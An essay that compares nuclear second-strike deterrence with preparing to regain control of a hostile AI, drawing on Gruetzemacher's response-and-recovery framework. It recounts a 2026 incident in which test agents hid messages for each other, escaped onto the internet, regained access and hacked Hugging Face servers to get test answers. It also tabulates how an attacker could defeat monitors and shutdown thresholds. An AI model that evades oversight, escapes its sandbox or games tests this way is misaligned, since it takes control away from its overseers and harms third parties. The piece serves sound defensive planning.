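Failing at any one of these stages makes success at the others worthless. Suppose a country has 100 bombers left, and 80% of those remaining get through each of the last five stages, so that about 33 destroy their targets (100 × 0.8^5). If the enemy has wrecked the communications network and only 10% receive their orders, the number falls to about 4.

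RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written a year later, also stressed communications. It argued that the people who decide whether to retaliate, and the network connecting them to the weapons, must survive the attack they are supposed to deter.

### Dispersal, hardening and submarines

Dispersal, or spreading weapons over more bases, forces the enemy to launch a bigger raid, which is harder to coordinate and easier to detect. But it's expensive. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could destroy it on the ground cost about $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the defender would lose at least ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent.

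Hardening means putting weapons in shelters that can withstand a nearby explosion, so that the enemy needs more accurate missiles or larger bombs. It works best alongside other measures. Wohlstetter expected the new Minuteman missile to do well even against missiles fired from the sea, because the air force could shelter it, disperse it and keep it ready to launch.

Submarines armed with Polaris missiles would survive by moving and staying hidden. But the enemy might jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that sent their orders. The missiles were also small, so they could carry fewer decoys to confuse enemy defences and were less effective against shelters. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the people had strong blast shelters.

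Keeping bombers in the air also protected them, but American bombers flew only about 31 hours a month, or 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of the force was airborne and ready for combat at any time.

The Defense Post (2024) concludes that the nuclear balance was not as delicate as Wohlstetter feared, because the United States deployed Minuteman and Polaris missiles from 1960. Soon American bombers, land-based missiles and submarines could survive a Soviet first strike and retaliate. This shows that Wohlstetter was too pessimistic about the new missiles, but not that deterrence was automatic. He had argued that deterrence would take sustained effort, and the United States made that effort.

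### What retaliation cannot restore

A second-strike force does not protect the country that owns it. Wohlstetter knew of no reliable way to prevent enormous damage to American cities in a surprise nuclear attack. He still favoured some civil defence because, if a war began by accident, it might mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million.

The American government later studied how well air defences, missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters could limit the damage from a Soviet attack. Kent, who led the study as an air force general, writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that it found the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of them with a larger attack, for less than the defences had cost. American policy then put more emphasis on being able to retaliate than on limiting damage.

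Retaliation cannot help a country recover, because it doesn't restore what the attacker destroyed or feed the survivors. A second-strike force succeeds by persuading the attacker not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a comment on Wohlstetter's argument, says a country should judge its deterrent by "what we would have left".

Deterrence also depends on how much the attacker expects to lose. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered extremely well. If its leaders expected to lose fewer in a nuclear war, and thought waiting was more dangerous, they might attack.

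A superintelligent attacker might be even harder to deter than a state, since it would have no population to protect. People could threaten to cut off its electricity and network connections, but they depend on the same power stations and networks. Carrying out the threat could harm the defender more than firing missiles at another country would harm a nuclear-armed state.

### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

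Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers how governments could prepare to carry out such a threat. He distinguishes losses of control that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse. People need a plan for reversing the first kind, and they have to prevent the second because no plan will help once it has happened.

His plan has two stages, response and recovery. Response begins with containment, which means cutting the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. People then have to neutralize the threat before they lift the restrictions, because otherwise the AI might start again from a copy they had missed. Recovery means repairing the damage done by both the AI and the response.

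The right response depends on whether the cause is an accident or an AI resisting on purpose. An accident might happen if many AIs reacted to each other faster than people could follow, like trading programs in a stock market crash. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the process, and engineers could restart it once they understood the problem. An AI that was resisting on purpose would adapt, so people would need to deliberately impose stronger measures and keep them in place until they had checked that the threat was gone.

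Gruetzemacher also sorts responses by how disruptive they would be. The mildest affect a single data centre at most. The next level restricts important infrastructure, and the most extreme shuts much of it down. He thinks such a shutdown could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical care. A government should therefore use each level only if the danger is roughly as great as the harm the response would do.

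Preparation can change that decision. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 trillion. Shutting down a country's networks would prevent the damage but cost $2 trillion, so a government that compared only these figures would leave them running. If stored food, spare equipment and practised emergency plans cut the cost of a shutdown to $500 billion, the government would have good reason to shut the networks down.

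### Moving cases from one group to the other

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" for two kinds of preparation. The first makes emergency measures less harmful. The second keeps those measures possible, so that an otherwise irreversible loss of control becomes extremely costly to reverse instead.

Governments could require robots to get regular permission from people to keep working, with the check built into the hardware so that software could not override it. They could also make sure that people can shut down large power stations by hand and that nobody can restart them remotely. An AI that had taken over the control software would still not have secure possession of the robots or the electricity.

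Gruetzemacher argues that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can build their defences on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get round. Even an AI that was extremely good at finding bugs could not close a mechanical switch over the internet if nothing connected the switch to a network. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that people could not imagine all of a superintelligence's methods, because they might not have to if every method had to overcome the same obstacle.

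An AI can get around the obstacle, perhaps by persuading an employee to close the switch or by exploiting a mistake in the equipment that checks permissions. Gruetzemacher accepts that defenders would need further measures against persuasion. He hopes to leave an AI with only methods that risk failure or detection. His examples also assume that systems that are secure today would still be secure against a superintelligence, which Buterin's critics dispute.

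Someone would also need to identify the cases in which regaining control would be impossible. Gruetzemacher proposes asking experts to list them and updating the list as technology changes. Nobody could be sure the list was complete, and an attacker would need only one case the experts had missed.

His framework covers what to do after people know they have lost control, and leaves detection and verification for later work. This omission matters a great deal because, in his most extreme cases, leaders would need to be very sure of the threat before accepting enormous harm, and they might not have time. He also leaves out most of the diplomacy, though a single government might be unable to reach an AI running in several countries without violating the other countries' sovereignty.

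### What control is for

Cutting off an AI does not necessarily give people back control of their lives. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who grows a great harvest but can't cook, and so stays hungry.

By their account, staying in control requires four things. People must be able to choose and change their goals. They must notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. They need enough different ways of acting to cope with whatever obstacles they meet. And the parts of an organization must pursue compatible goals.

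Some surprised defenders failed to meet the second requirement. In 1967 Nasser went hours without knowing what had happened, and in 1940 the French misdirected their air support.

People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. Suppose a government stops a hostile AI by shutting down the electricity grid for a month. The AI controls nobody, but hospitals have closed and many people can't get clean water. Gruetzemacher would say that containment had worked and recovery still lay ahead. Chin and colleagues' definition shows more clearly why the emergency isn't over, since people still can't reliably get what they need.

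The two approaches are mostly compatible. Gruetzemacher wants to judge a recovery partly by whether people can still change course afterwards, and thinks restoring the infrastructure while concentrating power in a few hands would be inadequate. This is close to the military meaning of recovery, in which the defender regains the ability to pursue its own aims.

Chin and colleagues' definition is broader and covers harm from AIs far below superintelligence. That makes it useful for deciding what to protect, but less useful for deciding when to declare an emergency, because some people lose some control over something almost every day. Gruetzemacher limits his framework to catastrophes for this reason.

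### Two breaches in the summer of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI had two chances to detect and stop AI agents that were operating outside their limits. OpenAI was testing how well these agents, AI models that could use computers and work on long tasks, could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or, in most cases, to communicate with each other.

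The first breach involved a server that supplied the agents with software. In mid-May, agents began leaving messages for each other on it, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to a test and to the improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.

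The agents' activity overloaded the server on July 4, and OpenAI investigated the next day. It took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw they had used. But the leaders handling the response did not understand the importance of the message board, and they restarted the tests on July 7. By July 8, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had found another way to leave messages and were back on the internet.

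The second breach affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents thought the company might have the answers to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and obtained some internal data. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that looked for unusual patterns in its security records. The company fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It made the attack public on July 16, without knowing whose AI was responsible.

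OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security tools did not alert it to the agents' continuing activity until July 19, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access. On July 20 the two companies compared what they had found and realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI had begun stopping the tests the day before, and now blocked them completely. It disclosed its role on July 21.

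By July 23 OpenAI had stopped all the work it knew of that used the models in question, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version. The kind of incomplete clean-up Gruetzemacher fears had already caused trouble on July 19, when agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software server.

### What the breaches tested

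Hugging Face recovered quickly because most of what it needed had survived, including working computers, trained staff and records of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. AI helped it analyse those records in hours rather than the usual days. But safeguards in the first commercial models it tried blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to an openly available model on its own machines, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

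A company that had to find, install and test an AI model under its own control during an attack might lose several days. This is the problem of ready forces on a small scale. Having such a model would also help if an attacker cut the company's internet connection or if the company no longer trusted its outside supplier.

The breaches also show how much detection depends on someone recognizing what an alert means. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company tested its monitors after it knew what had happened. It has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Under that rule, responders would not need to understand the whole problem before stopping the activity.

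Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from the company itself. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

Neither breach tested whether people could recover from an attack by a superintelligence. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to stop either company from recovering. Some refused to join in when they realized what the others were doing. The agents also left plenty of evidence, and investigators could rely on electricity, courts, police and outside experts. A hostile superintelligence would have reason to attack many of these first.

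The breaches are evidence that fixing the first problem may not remove the attacker. OpenAI fixed a real flaw on July 5 and 6, and the agents were back about a day after the tests restarted.

### If the attacker knows about the preparations

Governments and companies discuss many of their preparations in public, and an AI could read those discussions as well as Gruetzemacher's paper. After reaching the internet, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for their test, and concluded that finding the right answer would not be enough. The published design helped them plan, but it did not show how OpenAI's own version of the test differed, so they wasted effort by continuing to attack Hugging Face partly to satisfy a rule that OpenAI's version did not use.

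Wohlstetter thought planners should assume an intelligent enemy would study their weaknesses. He criticized planning around what he called "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", in which the Soviet Union attacked along the route where the United States had the best warning. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to prepare for an attack that existing monitoring would detect.

Some preparations still work when the attacker knows about them. The table gives a rough assessment of several.

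| Preparation | What an attacker could do if it knew | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine stored in many places | Destroy the largest stores or block deliveries | High, because it would have to find and attack many sites |
| Power stations that people can shut down by hand | Persuade or threaten the operators, or build its own supply | High while it depends on those power stations |
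| Several independent ways of monitoring AIs | Look for a weakness they share | High if they really are independent |
| Weapons or equipment that move and hide | Search for them | High while their positions stay secret |
| Automatic shutdown at a fixed threshold | Stay below the threshold, or cause false alarms until people turn it off | High for accidents, low against a careful attacker |
| A backup plan that depends on secrecy | Plan around it or sabotage it | Low |

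Missile submarines are the clearest example of a preparation that still works even though everyone knows about it. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discussed them with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, though they were asking whether AI could help one state destroy another's nuclear forces, not what an AI might do by itself. Submarines are hard to find because radar is of little use under water, the oceans are enormous, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

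The attacker would also have to find all of the defender's submarines at once. If it had an independent 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines, it would have only a 60% chance of finding all ten (0.95^10), and a single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders could lower the attacker's odds further with cheap decoys, such as underwater speakers that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker also could not test the whole plan in advance.

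Lalwani and Winter-Levy admit that AI might find methods nobody has thought of. A state might also get much better at analysing the data it already collects, and its rivals might not notice in time to respond. The most plausible danger may be an attack on the communications that link leaders to their weapons, which was also one of Wohlstetter's main concerns.

Several defences help much less if they share a weakness. If three independent monitors each miss 10% of attacks, all three miss only one attack in a thousand. But if the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a single flaw that disables all of them, the chance of missing an attack rises to about 5%. The danger is real. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the July breach OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.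 OpenAI now recommends overlapping controls that do not depend on each other, and continual testing, because ordinary changes to a system can open new gaps.

Some preparations help more if the attacker knows about them. A second-strike force that nobody had heard of could not deter anyone. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks that visible defences, and a believable willingness to use emergency measures, could discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. But, as with Buterin's proposed defences, an AI might wait if it expected to get stronger.

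Food stores, backup power and manual controls would also be useful after a storm, a war or a cyberattack by people, so a government can justify them without deciding how likely an AI takeover is. Gruetzemacher thinks it would be much easier to get agreement on such measures than on slowing AI development. But he notes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and no state has acted on their findings.
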